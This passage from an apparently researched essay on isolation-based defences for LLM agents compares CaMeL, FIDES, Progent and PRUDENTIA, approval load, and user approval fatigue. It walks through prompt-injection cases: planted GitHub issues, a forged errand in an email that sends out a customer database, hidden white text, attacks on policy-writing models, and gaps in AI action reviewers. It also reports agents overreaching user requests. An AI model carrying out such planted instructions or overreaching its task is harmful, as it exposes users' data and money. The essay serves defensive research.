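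Tallam and Miller's remedies also reduce the number of separate policies. They recommend Rego, which Microsoft later chose, because many tools can share one Rego rule. They propose three risk tiers. Reading public or open data would require a basic check. Changes within the user's own workspace would require confirmation if an argument was untrusted. Sending email or money would require the full checks and multi-factor approval. As with the two general rules, someone would have to assign each tool to a tier and revise the choice when the tool changed.

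### Missing and mistaken labels

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of what happens when a developer forgets to label a tool. In its May 2026 announcement, it wrote that the software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, and asked developers whether a stricter default would suit them. Narisetty and colleagues also report that forgotten labels default to trusted. In its documentation, however, Microsoft says that unlabelled tool output defaults to untrusted and public.

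Under two further rules in the documentation, a single piece of content without a label counts as trusted and public, and a tool without a declaration passes on the combined label of its inputs. The second rule suits a tool that only transforms text, but if it applied to a web search for words the user had typed, the results would count as trusted. A developer would have to test the installed version to find out which rule takes precedence.

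Even the stricter default protects only against untrusted instructions, because unlabelled data counts as public in both accounts. If a developer connects a payroll database and forgets to label it, a policy that checks only confidentiality will let the agent send salaries to anyone.

Microsoft's GitHub example has only four tools, but it is unclear about what they may do, as well as about data. One setting lists the tools that may run after the agent has read untrusted text, and the only tool listed is `read_issue`. Yet in Microsoft's account of an attack, `read_file` also runs after the agent has read a malicious issue. Microsoft also writes that the software refuses to call `post_comment` while untrusted text is in the context, but the example's code only forbids that tool to reveal private data. If only the limit in the code applies, an attacker could dictate a public comment. If the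 written description is right, the agent would need approval to comment on any issue it had read, and commenting on issues is a central part of its job.

Labels can also be wrong. Microsoft and GitHub label content from private repositories as trusted, but an employee may have pasted a customer's bug report into one. Narisetty and colleagues describe the same problem with user requests, which these systems trust by default. If a user pastes text from a web page into a request, the system trusts any attacker's text in it as much as the user's own words.

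Microsoft's software has a dry-run mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. Developers can read the log to see which calls the policies would have stopped, and switch enforcement on once the rate of false alarms is acceptable. A dry run doesn't reveal calls that the policies wrongly allow, because a payroll record mislabeled as public, for example, never triggers a warning.

### Letting a model write the policies

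The two general rules guard against planted instructions but do little to prevent the model's own mistakes. If an agent misunderstands a trusted request and deletes the wrong folder, the rule for trusted actions allows the deletion. A narrower policy would permit only what the current task requires.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that no one is clearly placed to write such a policy. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but a general agent has no fixed purpose until the user types a request. In the paper's example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in the user's account.

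The user might then ask for a summary of the same issue, which needs different permissions. The system could clear the agent's memory and write a new policy, but the agent would lose useful context. It could instead revise the policy while untrusted text from the issue is still in the context, but an instruction planted in that text might influence the revision. Christodorescu and colleagues list predicting policies from natural-language tasks as an open research problem. They favour policy languages that let software work out how a revision changes the agent's overall privileges. Progent's solver does a version of this by comparing an old policy with a new one.

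Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent's automatic policies with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy author. They used the first eight user tasks in each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office suites, paired each task with every attack in its suite, and ran the test three times. The policies could widen as well as narrow during a task.

| Tasks | Attack success, plain agent | Attack success, Progent | Tasks solved under attack, plain agent | Tasks solved under attack, Progent |
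|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In banking, the policies stopped most attacks without reducing the number of tasks solved. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even against the plain agent, so Progent cut the number of completed tasks by about half with no measured gain in security. Some of the blocked calls may have been legitimate, but the agent may also have failed because a 7-billion-parameter model handles error messages poorly. The defended runs also needed about 15 times as many model calls. The survey that tested Progent with handwritten rules found a loss of only about five percentage points, but it used the much stronger GPT-4o.

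Narisetty and colleagues then attacked the model that updates the policy. The planted text described the harmful action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, to get the model to add it to the permissions. Attack success fell slightly, to 2.6%. They suggest that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to the defence. The Progent paper had reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for its own attacks on the updating model, with GPT-4o and a simulated user who approved every change.

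These figures measure a policy's accuracy only indirectly. A policy can permit far more than a task needs and still score well if none of the benchmark's attacks uses the extra permission. A direct test would compare each model-written policy with the smallest set of permissions that allows the task to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues did not make that comparison. They note that AgentDyn's designers tested Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT on that benchmark's less predictable tasks and found problems with assigning policies and with blocking legitimate actions.

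Conseca, a 2025 design, generates a policy for each task from trusted context alone, and ordinary code then enforces it. This keeps planted instructions away from the model that writes the policy, but that model also can't use information the agent discovers during the task. Narisetty and colleagues' comparison gives no accuracy figure for Conseca. Stanley and colleagues note that systems of this kind still rely on a trusted model to write the policy.

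Miniscope, another system that Stanley and colleagues describe, works out the fewest account permissions a task needs and asks the user to grant them temporarily or permanently. It restricts access to services but doesn't guarantee what happens to the data afterwards. GAAP builds its policy from the user's answers to questions about individual disclosures, and stores those answers for later tasks. It therefore doesn't need a model to predict the policy, but the user has to define it.

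For browser agents, ceLLMate enforces policies on the messages that the browser sends to a website. These messages make clear what an action does, such as posting a comment, which the screen position of a click does not. Each website's developers must supply information about what the messages do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe predicting these policies automatically from a user's request as a problem for future research.

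All of these approaches leave something for a person to review, whether a request for wider permissions in Progent or a permission that may last beyond the current task in Miniscope and GAAP. The reviewer has to notice when a permission is broader than necessary, which requires knowing both the task and the tool. None of the studies described here tested how well people do this.

### Fitting isolation to an existing agent

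In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues compared how easily developers can add CaMeL, Progent, FORGE and Conseca to an existing agent. CaMeL requires a rewrite, and Conseca requires developers to split the planner from the rest of the agent. Progent, which can run as a proxy, and FORGE, which checks actions against rules written in the logic language Datalog, need no changes to the agent. From these two systems, the researchers conclude that adding a defence to an existing agent is already a solved problem, at least for prototypes.

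They work at LaunchSafe, a security company that has an interest in that conclusion because it is building its own tools on this kind of defence. They ran Progent themselves but classified the other systems based on what the designers wrote. The comparison also covers only the enforcement code. A company that installs a proxy in an afternoon still has to write the rules, or let a model write them and review the results.

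A proxy also limits what those rules can express. It has access to the text that tools return and the arguments the agent sends, but not to the model's reasoning in between. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that a model can rework untrusted text in its hidden reasoning until the proxy can't recognise it in an argument. They leave open whether a proxy could track where an argument's content came from without access to the model's internals. For now, a developer who doesn't want to rewrite the agent mostly has to rely on rules about arguments, like the one that would send competitors' quotes to Harbour Plumbing.

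Developers who build an agent with Microsoft's framework can now add FIDES using only the configuration object, although Narisetty and colleagues' comparison lists it as requiring a new planner. Microsoft says developers can add it later without changing their tools. Unchanged tools get the default labels, however, so developers would still have to edit any tools that need more precise ones.

Microsoft and GitHub have also added an experimental version to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. They had to make the agent keep a label for its context, update it after each tool result, attach it to every tool call and check the policies. The gateway can label results from servers that don't support labels, but it can't make these changes to an agent. Microsoft says Copilot CLI so far enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server.

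## Approvals, waiting and mid-task changes for the person using the agent

Someone who types "Do the items on the list Maya emailed me" wants an email to determine what the agent does next, which isolation is designed to prevent. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL and similar designs handle such tasks by asking the user to endorse the action. They say no one has a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely, and they consider this the deepest open problem in the area.

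### A list that the planner can't read

Suppose Maya's email lists ten errands, among them paying Harbour Plumbing, moving a meeting and sending Ben a file. A plain agent opens the email and works down the list. CaMeL's planner has to write its program before anyone has opened the email, so it can only prepare for the errands it expects:

```
email = read_emails(sender="Maya")
errands = query_quarantined_llm("List the errands", email,
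                                output_schema=list[Errand])
for e in errands:
    if e.kind == "payment":
        send_payment(recipient=e.account, amount=e.amount)
    elif e.kind == "meeting":
        create_event(date=e.date, people=e.people)
    elif e.kind == "message":
        send_email(to=e.recipient, body=e.text)
```

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* uses the term "branch steering" for cases like this, where untrusted data, here the email, can determine which planned branch runs but can't add a new one. If Maya also wants a birthday cake, the program has no branch for it and doesn't do that errand. A planner could write more branches, but each one would give a forger another action to choose from. The account numbers and recipients still come from the email, so the policies would stop most of these calls and ask the user anyway.

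*IPIGuard* (2025) calls this a "Dynamic Planning Task" because later tool calls depend on earlier results. Its exception for read-only tools would let the agent look for Ben's file during the run, but the agent could send the file only if the original plan included an email.

Fixed plans also fail for ordinary technical reasons. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) give the examples of an outdated tool and a missing software package. They argue that agents must be able to revise their plans and policies during a task, even though this gives untrusted data a way to influence both. According to a count they cite, only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo require a new plan or policy partway through, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle Maya's list.

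Planning in advance may work better than this suggests. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that a single plan can operate desktop applications even though the planner can't see the screen. The planner writes checks into the program, such as whether a dialog box has opened, and a branch for each answer. Many tasks that seem to depend on what the agent finds are predictable enough for this. Maya's list is harder because the planner doesn't know what the errands are. The paper identifies this kind of dependence on data as the main limit, and notes that a vague request can make the number of branches grow exponentially.

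Some questions can't be settled in advance even by a perfect model. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise all "urgent" emails, where only the user knows what counts as urgent. A plain agent can look through the inbox and ask about the borderline cases. CaMeL's planner can ask what "urgent" means before it starts, but it can't base the question on the emails.

Designs for web pages have a similar difficulty with free text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes one that covers untrusted parts of a page with placeholders. A quarantined model can answer questions about the hidden content with a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. If the task needs a free-text answer, the user has to approve it. An agent could therefore count Maya's errands by itself but would need the user's approval to learn what they were.

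### Waiting for a plan

CaMeL users wait longer for the first visible result because the planner must write the whole program before any tool runs. When other teams reran CaMeL, it took at least 3.5 times as long per task as a plain agent. Experiments with chatbots suggest that the effect of delays on users depends on the kind of conversation.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, asked 240 people to do short writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, and delayed the first word of each response by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay made little difference to how people used the system. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer, apparently because people took the longer pause as a sign that the system was deliberating. But some of the longer waits caused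 frustration or doubts about reliability.

Delays did more harm in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), where 54 people talked to virtual agents that took between 1.5 and 6.5 seconds to respond. Slower responses reduced trust and willingness to continue. Thirty-one participants liked the fastest agent best, and 33 liked the slowest least. People probably expect quicker replies in conversation than when they ask for a piece of writing.

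Neither experiment tested an agent that used tools, and neither reported how often people abandoned a task. With an agent, the wait matters less if the user can do something else. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that people can't start a large task and walk away if the agent keeps asking for approval. If Maya's list takes three minutes but the agent asks for approval after one, a user who has gone to lunch will find the task unfinished an hour later. A single approval can therefore add more delay than all the extra model calls.

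### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues proposed two measures of how much an agent depends on a person. They take a run τ, which is the series of tool calls an agent makes on a task, and count the calls that fail the policy and so need approval. They write this count as v(τ). For *n* tasks, the measures are:

- approval load = the sum of v(τᵢ) over all tasks that the agent solves
- TCR@k = (number of tasks solved with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

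TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 includes only tasks that the agent finishes without asking anyone. TCR@∞ allows any number of approvals and is the same as AgentDojo's usual success rate.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks and solves four, which need 0, 0, 1 and 10 approvals. Its approval load is 11, and its TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60% and TCR@10 is 80%. If one approval could replace the ten, the load would fall to 2 and TCR@1 would rise to 80%. TCR@0 would not change, because the user would still have to be there to give that approval.

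Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because they expect a user to stop an agent that is making no progress. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that the policy had blocked. A user would have to answer a few of those requests before giving up, so the user's true burden is higher than the approval load. Leaving out failures also favours an agent that solves only the easy tasks.

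### Approval load on AgentDojo and WASP

No people took part in these experiments. The team ran each agent on tasks without attacks, counted the calls that would have needed approval, and treated them all as approved. The plain agent had to ask before every consequential action, such as a payment or a message. Basic-IFC, the plain loop with labels, had to ask only when an action failed the policy. The table gives the total approvals across AgentDojo, averaged over five runs.

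| Model | Plain agent | Basic-IFC | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |

Adding labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 without reducing task success. With each model, the plain agent and Basic-IFC solved exactly the same share of tasks, so the team may have counted approvals in the same runs under two different rules.

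Kolluri and colleagues report that PRUDENTIA, which plans around the policies, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, a figure that comes from o4-mini. With GPT-5, approvals fell by a factor of 5.7, but with GPT-4o they tripled. FIDES needed few approvals with GPT-4o partly because its success rate was only 56.3%, but PRUDENTIA also needed almost three times as many per solved task. GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that isn't a reasoning model, and the team found that reasoning models handle hidden variables better. PRUDENTIA also uses more tokens and turns than FIDES.

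Much of PRUDENTIA's advantage comes from tasks like Maya's list, where the agent must read untrusted data to decide what to do. On these tasks, PRUDENTIA reduced the load by up to 2.5 times compared with FIDES.

On WASP, the benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, the plain agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and site, while PRUDENTIA needed none. Labels alone would have avoided almost none of these approvals, because an agent's context becomes untrusted, and stays so, once it reads a page containing users' posts. PRUDENTIA hides the posts, so it can click and type without losing its trusted context.

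The 84 test cases pair many different attacks with only two user requests, so the result is less general than it may seem from the number of cases. Neither request depends on what other people wrote. A request to "do what the latest comment asks" would be much closer to Maya's list, and PRUDENTIA would probably have to ask the user about it.

### Comparing agents with the same number of approvals

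These measures can test Kolluri and colleagues' objection that earlier studies compared TCR@0 for isolated agents with TCR@∞ for plain agents. The next table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks solved with no approvals (TCR@0) and with unlimited approvals (TCR@∞).

| Model | Plain, none | Plain, unlimited | FIDES, none | FIDES, unlimited | PRUDENTIA, none | PRUDENTIA, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
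| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 72.2 | 50.3 | 56.3 | 42.5 | 61.4 |
| o3-mini | 24.3 | 62.5 | 50.1 | 64.3 | 59.1 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | 32.8 | 70.1 | 53.2 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 80.0 |

With o4-mini, FIDES scores 53.2% in the usual comparison, 16.9 percentage points below the plain agent's 70.1%. But FIDES is 20.4 points ahead if neither agent may ask for approval, and 5.6 points ahead if both may ask without limit. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA solves as many tasks without any approvals as the plain agent does with unlimited approvals.

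This argument explains only part of the loss for GPT-4o. FIDES has a deficit of 21.9 points in the usual comparison, and 15.9 points remain when both agents have unlimited approvals. GPT-4o solved fewer tasks because it worked less well with variables, a problem that human help did not fix in this test.

The comparison also depends on plain agents needing approval for every consequential action, which many users no longer accept. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission prompts switched off. In August 2026, the company began making a model the default reviewer of each action for most subscribers. A plain agent set up either way can complete most of its tasks without asking anyone. For its user, isolation would then mean fewer completed tasks in exchange for stronger protection.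 In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted.

Approvals also guard against the model's own mistakes, which isolation does not. Kolluri and colleagues note that companies may require approvals for legal or safety reasons. If a company requires a person to approve every payment, a trusted label won't remove that step.

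### Vouching for the whole email

When PRUDENTIA reaches Maya's email, it can ask the user to vouch for the message, a step Kolluri and colleagues call endorsement. If the user agrees, the system relabels the email as trusted, and the planner can read it and run all ten errands without asking again. If the planner reads the email without an endorsement, each errand needs its own approval.

Asking the user for an endorsement isn't always worthwhile. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. PRUDENTIA's initial plan states that it won't need any consequential tools after it reads the data, so it opens the calendar entries and the email and completes the task without asking the user to approve anything.

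That run also shows that approval load does not count the user's work in spotting suspicious content. The search for the password email returned two messages, one from the company's support address and one from an unfamiliar AOL address. PRUDENTIA took the link from the company's message. If it had taken the link from the AOL message, the approval load would still have been zero, and the user would have had to notice that the link was suspicious. Narisetty and colleagues note that controls on an agent's actions do not stop it from showing harmful text to the user.

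Endorsing an email is risky because it turns off the protection for everything in the email at once. Suppose a forger has added an eleventh errand to Maya's list, to send the customer database to an outside address. Once the user endorses the email, the system treats that errand as a trusted instruction. The policy for outgoing messages lets the agent send data on a trusted instruction, even to someone who has no permission to read it, so the agent can send the database without asking.

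With separate approvals, the eleventh errand would appear as its own request, naming the file and the recipient. Wrongly approving one request would let through only one action, but the user would have to stay alert through ten harmless requests to catch the eleventh. With endorsement, the user has to be alert only once, at the start, when they can see the text but not what the agent will do with it.

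The request also has to show the same text the model will read. If the forger wrote the extra errand in white letters on a white background, a user reading the email in the inbox would see only Maya's ten errands.

Kolluri and colleagues did not give PRUDENTIA a matching option for confidentiality that would let the user clear a private document for release in general. They reasoned that whether to share private information depends on the situation, so people should approve each disclosure. A similar objection applies to endorsement. A user might trust Maya to arrange a meeting but want to check a payment she requests.

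### How people answer approval requests

Kolluri and colleagues assume in their simulations that people approve what they should and stop every attack. Observed behaviour is much less reliable. People who face many requests can develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier account. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had an outside firm test 1,053 paid participants on a coding exercise. Partway through, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

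The participants worked in a test environment, where they had little to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic published the results to argue for replacing these requests with its own reviewing model. Still, a decline of this size supports asking less often.

Fatigue can also lead people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that missing or poorly informed user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information, such as the name of a script but not what the script would do.

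More informative approval requests help, but they take longer to answer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four approval screens. In one example, a user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the attachment. The recipient and file name look normal, so a conventional request gives no sign of the problem.

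| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated where the attachment's contents came from and linked to the supporting events. Participants gave fewer than half as many unsafe approvals with it as with the short description, but they took twice as long to decide and found it considerably more demanding. Its advantage over the full history was small enough to be due to chance. The study was exploratory, and half the requests were unsafe, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

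An isolated agent already tracks where data comes from, so it could produce such a screen more easily than a plain agent could. Kolluri and colleagues suggest using labels and data origins this way but leave the screen's design to future work.

The times also help test whether fewer approvals mean less work. Suppose a FIDES request takes 16.3 seconds, like the short description, and a PRUDENTIA request takes 33.2 seconds because the user has to check where a document came from. With o4-mini, FIDES's 36.8 approvals would take 10.0 minutes and PRUDENTIA's 19.2 would take 10.6, so PRUDENTIA would save no time. With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA would still be faster, at 4.0 minutes compared with 11.2 for FIDES. This estimate combines two unrelated experiments, but it shows that fewer approvals can leave the user's total time about the same.

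*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found something similar with real people. 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

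The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. Total time, including setting the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. People chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they put off most of the decisions. They then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each request individually.

The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the second group saw only requests that its own rules had set to "ask". The experiment involved an overeager agent rather than an attacker, and nobody's money or data was at risk. Even so, asking people less often did not make them more careful in this experiment.

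In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes and 3% of its requests for individual actions, which is one sign that people look harder at larger decisions. Many of those rejections are probably unrelated to security, since a user may simply prefer another approach. Endorsing an email is also a different kind of decision, because the user is judging whether to trust a source rather than whether to accept a plan. None of these experiments tested email endorsement. A direct test would give people Maya's list with one forged errand and compare how many catch the forgery when they endorse the email once and when they approve each errand.

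## What deployments and practitioners show about the limits on adoption

Software companies have released parts of isolation-based designs, mostly as optional or experimental features. Microsoft added FIDES to its Python agent library in May 2026 as an experiment. GitHub Copilot CLI tracks labels only when a user turns on a feature flag, and GitHub's MCP server attaches labels to its results only when developers request them. In Chrome, Google shields one part of its browsing agent from web content but lets the planner read web pages.

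Isolation designs are new, many developers may not know about them, and a company can run an isolated agent internally without announcing it, so limited use in public products doesn't mean that developers tried isolation and rejected it. Microsoft has kept working on FIDES since first shipping it in version 1.3.0 of the library's core package. A later release, listed in Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes*, requires version 1.26 for several companion packages, partly because of newer FIDES functions. Release notes don't show how many agents use those functions. Microsoft claims that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of allowed actions, but it offers no data.

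### Four explanations

Several things could be holding adoption back, and each would leave different traces.

| Possible main limit | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Engineering and running costs | Designs with ready-made labels and policies spread first. Companies avoid defences that add model calls, and use more isolation as tokens get cheaper. |
| Lost task success | Developers loosen isolation where it blocks legitimate work. Adoption rises as newer models get better at working with hidden data. |
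| Cheaper defences judged good enough | Companies test filters and model training against a level of risk they accept, and offer stricter protection to people at unusual risk. |
| Poor fit with open-ended tasks | Agents with a fixed job adopt isolation before general assistants do, even when models improve and prices fall. |

Some companies say why they chose a defence, but for others we can only infer the reason from what they built. Most of this evidence comes from firms that sell agents or agent software, so it can't replace surveys and interviews with the teams that run the agents.

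### Companies already add model calls for security

Google and Anthropic have both added model calls for security, which suggests that computation is not the main obstacle to adoption. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks every action the browser's agent proposes.

Suppose a user asks the agent to put a T-shirt in a shopping cart. The planner reads the shop's page and proposes an action. The critic receives a description of the action without the page's text, and approves the action because it serves the request. If an instruction hidden on the page led the planner to propose a bank transfer, the critic should veto it. The planner would then receive feedback and try again, and after repeated failures it could return control to the user.

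Parker writes that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. In those designs the shielded model chooses the actions, but in Chrome the planner chooses them after reading untrusted pages, and the shielded critic can only accept or reject them. If a page steered the planner to the wrong T-shirt, the critic could therefore accept it, because adding a T-shirt still serves the request.

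Anthropic also adds checks to its coding agent, Claude Code. In auto mode, a probe scans the text that tools return before the agent reads it, and a classifier model reviews the agent's tool calls. According to the software news site InfoQ (2026), the review has two stages to limit delay and computation. A fast filter handles most calls, and only uncertain or risky ones get deeper analysis.

An example with invented numbers shows how much time this can save. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls in 60 seconds. If the fast filter takes 0.3 seconds per call and two calls each need a further three-second review, the checks add 12 seconds, or 20%. Reviewing every call for three seconds would add 60 seconds. CaMeL took at least 3.5 times as long as a plain agent when other teams re-ran it. At that ratio, this task would take at least 210 seconds in total.

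Chrome's agent also scans each page for planted instructions while the planner is working, so the two waits overlap. Companies seem willing to pay for extra model calls if the delay stays short. Users accept long runs for some purposes. OpenAI's Deep Research tool, for example, searches the web and opens many pages before it answers.

None of this shows that Google or Anthropic rejected a design like CaMeL because of its running cost. Parker gives no figures for the critic's cost or delay, and doesn't name cost as a reason for letting the planner read pages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) mentions cost in a different context. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would, but adds that using one isn't always feasible or cost-effective.

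### Policies as the larger expense

The CaMeL paper, as quoted by Willison, lists the need for users to specify and maintain security policies as a weakness. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. Asking end users to think about such policies makes him "deeply nervous". He hopes someone will combine well-chosen defaults with a clear interface.

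Anthropic gives a similar reason for offering auto mode. Its *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes sandboxing, which limits what an agent's tools can reach on a computer or network, as safe but hard to maintain because each new capability needs configuring. Sandboxing is a related technique, but it doesn't separate the planner from untrusted text, so applying this reason to CaMeL or FIDES is an inference. The inference is reasonable because both also need new labels or rules when a developer adds a tool.

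Microsoft, which promotes FIDES, tells developers to stay with plain tool calling when they are prototyping and labelling would slow them down, when the agent has no tools that can do damage, or when its data comes from one trusted source and goes to one trusted destination. Developers who leave out isolation in these cases are following Microsoft's guidance, so counting every agent without isolation as a failure to adopt would overstate the problem.

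If policy work were the main limit on adoption, isolation should appear first where someone has already done that work, and there are signs of this. GitHub labels the results from its MCP server, so developers who connect to it don't have to write the labels themselves. Copilot CLI comes with policies for selected tools from that server but doesn't yet support other servers. Microsoft says that GitHub's agentic workflows, another product for running agents on code repositories, use a similar approach to labelling.

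But this pattern has other possible explanations. Microsoft owns GitHub and could start with its own products whatever the main obstacle was. GitHub data is also unusually easy to label, because each repository is already either public or private. About a year earlier, researchers had shown that a planted issue in a public repository could make a coding assistant leak data from a private one, which gave the companies a specific attack to stop. A stronger test would compare how often outside developers switch on FIDES for servers that come with policies and servers that don't.

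### Whether the burden is really the obstacle

Narisetty and colleagues argue that difficult deployment doesn't explain limited adoption, since Progent and FORGE already fit existing agents. They think the main gap is in testing. Researchers had published low attack success rates for twelve earlier defences, mostly filters and training methods, but attackers who knew how the defences worked later beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Architectural defences have faced much less of this kind of testing.

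A cautious company might therefore wait because it doubts the benefits rather than because of the overhead. Narisetty and colleagues infer this gap from published evaluations and did not ask companies why they wait. Their comparison covers the tools' capabilities but not how many teams use them. If having to rewrite an agent were the main obstacle, Progent and FORGE should be spreading faster than CaMeL. Usage figures for all three could show whether they are.

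The other main objection to the burden explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, and customers already pay for models that reason at length and agents that make many calls. But lower token prices don't reduce the time it takes to decide what each tool may do.

CaMeL's extra tokens in the GPT-4o runs that Bhagwatkar and colleagues counted would cost about 7 cents per task at Claude Opus 5.5 prices without caching. Assigning labels and rules to 300 tools, estimated earlier to take 50 to 600 hours, would cost $5,000 to $60,000 at $100 an hour, as much as the extra tokens for about 71,000 to 857,000 tasks. If token prices halved, that range would double to about 143,000 to 1.7 million tasks.

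These sums depend on assumed hours and wages, but whether tokens or policy work is the larger expense depends on the number of tasks. A firm that runs 1,000 tasks a month would pay $70 a month for the extra tokens, so policy work would remain its larger expense for years. A service that runs a million tasks a month would pay $70,000 a month. If it could avoid the extra tokens, it would save enough in the first month to cover even the higher labour estimate. Lower token prices would help the large service much more than the small firm.

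Other methods can also reduce the work of writing policies, such as GitHub's shared labels, model-written rules, and policies based on the hints that tools already include. If these methods spread and developers still avoid isolation, policy writing was probably not the main limit on adoption.

### A strict policy can look like a failed task

Kolluri and colleagues note that strict policies have cut agents' completion rate on AgentDojo tasks by up to 30%. They say the best defences against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes, also look unappealing because they hurt performance.

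A developer who tries isolation may have the same impression for a reason unrelated to the model's ability. Suppose an agent pays 100 invoices a month and 20 come from suppliers that aren't on the list of saved payees. The purchasing department has checked 15 of the 20, but the agent can use the department's records only if a developer connects them.

| Policy for accounts not on the list | Invoices the agent pays alone | Approvals | Unpaid invoices | Other effect |
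|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the payment | 80 | 0 | 20 | – |
| Ask the user | 80 | 20 | 0 | Interruptions |
| Check purchasing records, then ask | 95 | 5 | 0 | Extra code to maintain |
| Allow the payment | 100 | 0 | 0 | Forged account numbers go through |

Every row has the same agent and tasks but a different policy, which determines whether the developer sees failed tasks, approval requests, engineering work or weaker security. A developer who tried only the blocking policy might conclude that isolation makes agents unreliable, although better data about suppliers would prevent 15 of the 20 failures.

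FIDES makes this mistake easy because by default it blocks any call that violates a policy. A developer has to change a setting to have it ask the user instead. An agent that has read an untrusted bug report may also be unable to edit an unrelated file later in the same session, because its context stays untrusted unless the developer removes the report. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation and is considering labels that apply to single messages or fade as old text leaves the context.

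Google is more open about its concern over blocked tasks than about any concern over cost. Chrome's designers planned to keep two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A gating function with no access to web content decides which sites are relevant. This design would limit how far a manipulated agent could carry data between sites. The first version tracks only the sites where the agent may click and type. Parker says it is hard to strike the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affect users' tasks, and that Google will adjust them to reduce "unnecessary friction".

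If isolation lowers task success mainly because models are weak, the loss should shrink as models improve. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with unlimited approvals, FIDES solved fewer tasks than the plain agent with GPT-4o but more with GPT-5. A team that rejected isolation after testing it on a 2024 model might therefore get a different result today. But newer models won't fix a policy whose list of payees leaves out real suppliers, so part of the loss will remain until someone improves the policy.

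### What companies accept as good enough

OpenAI's public statements fit the idea that companies consider their other defences sufficient for most people. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. For the rest, it uses a system called Safe Url, which detects when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation. OpenAI then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

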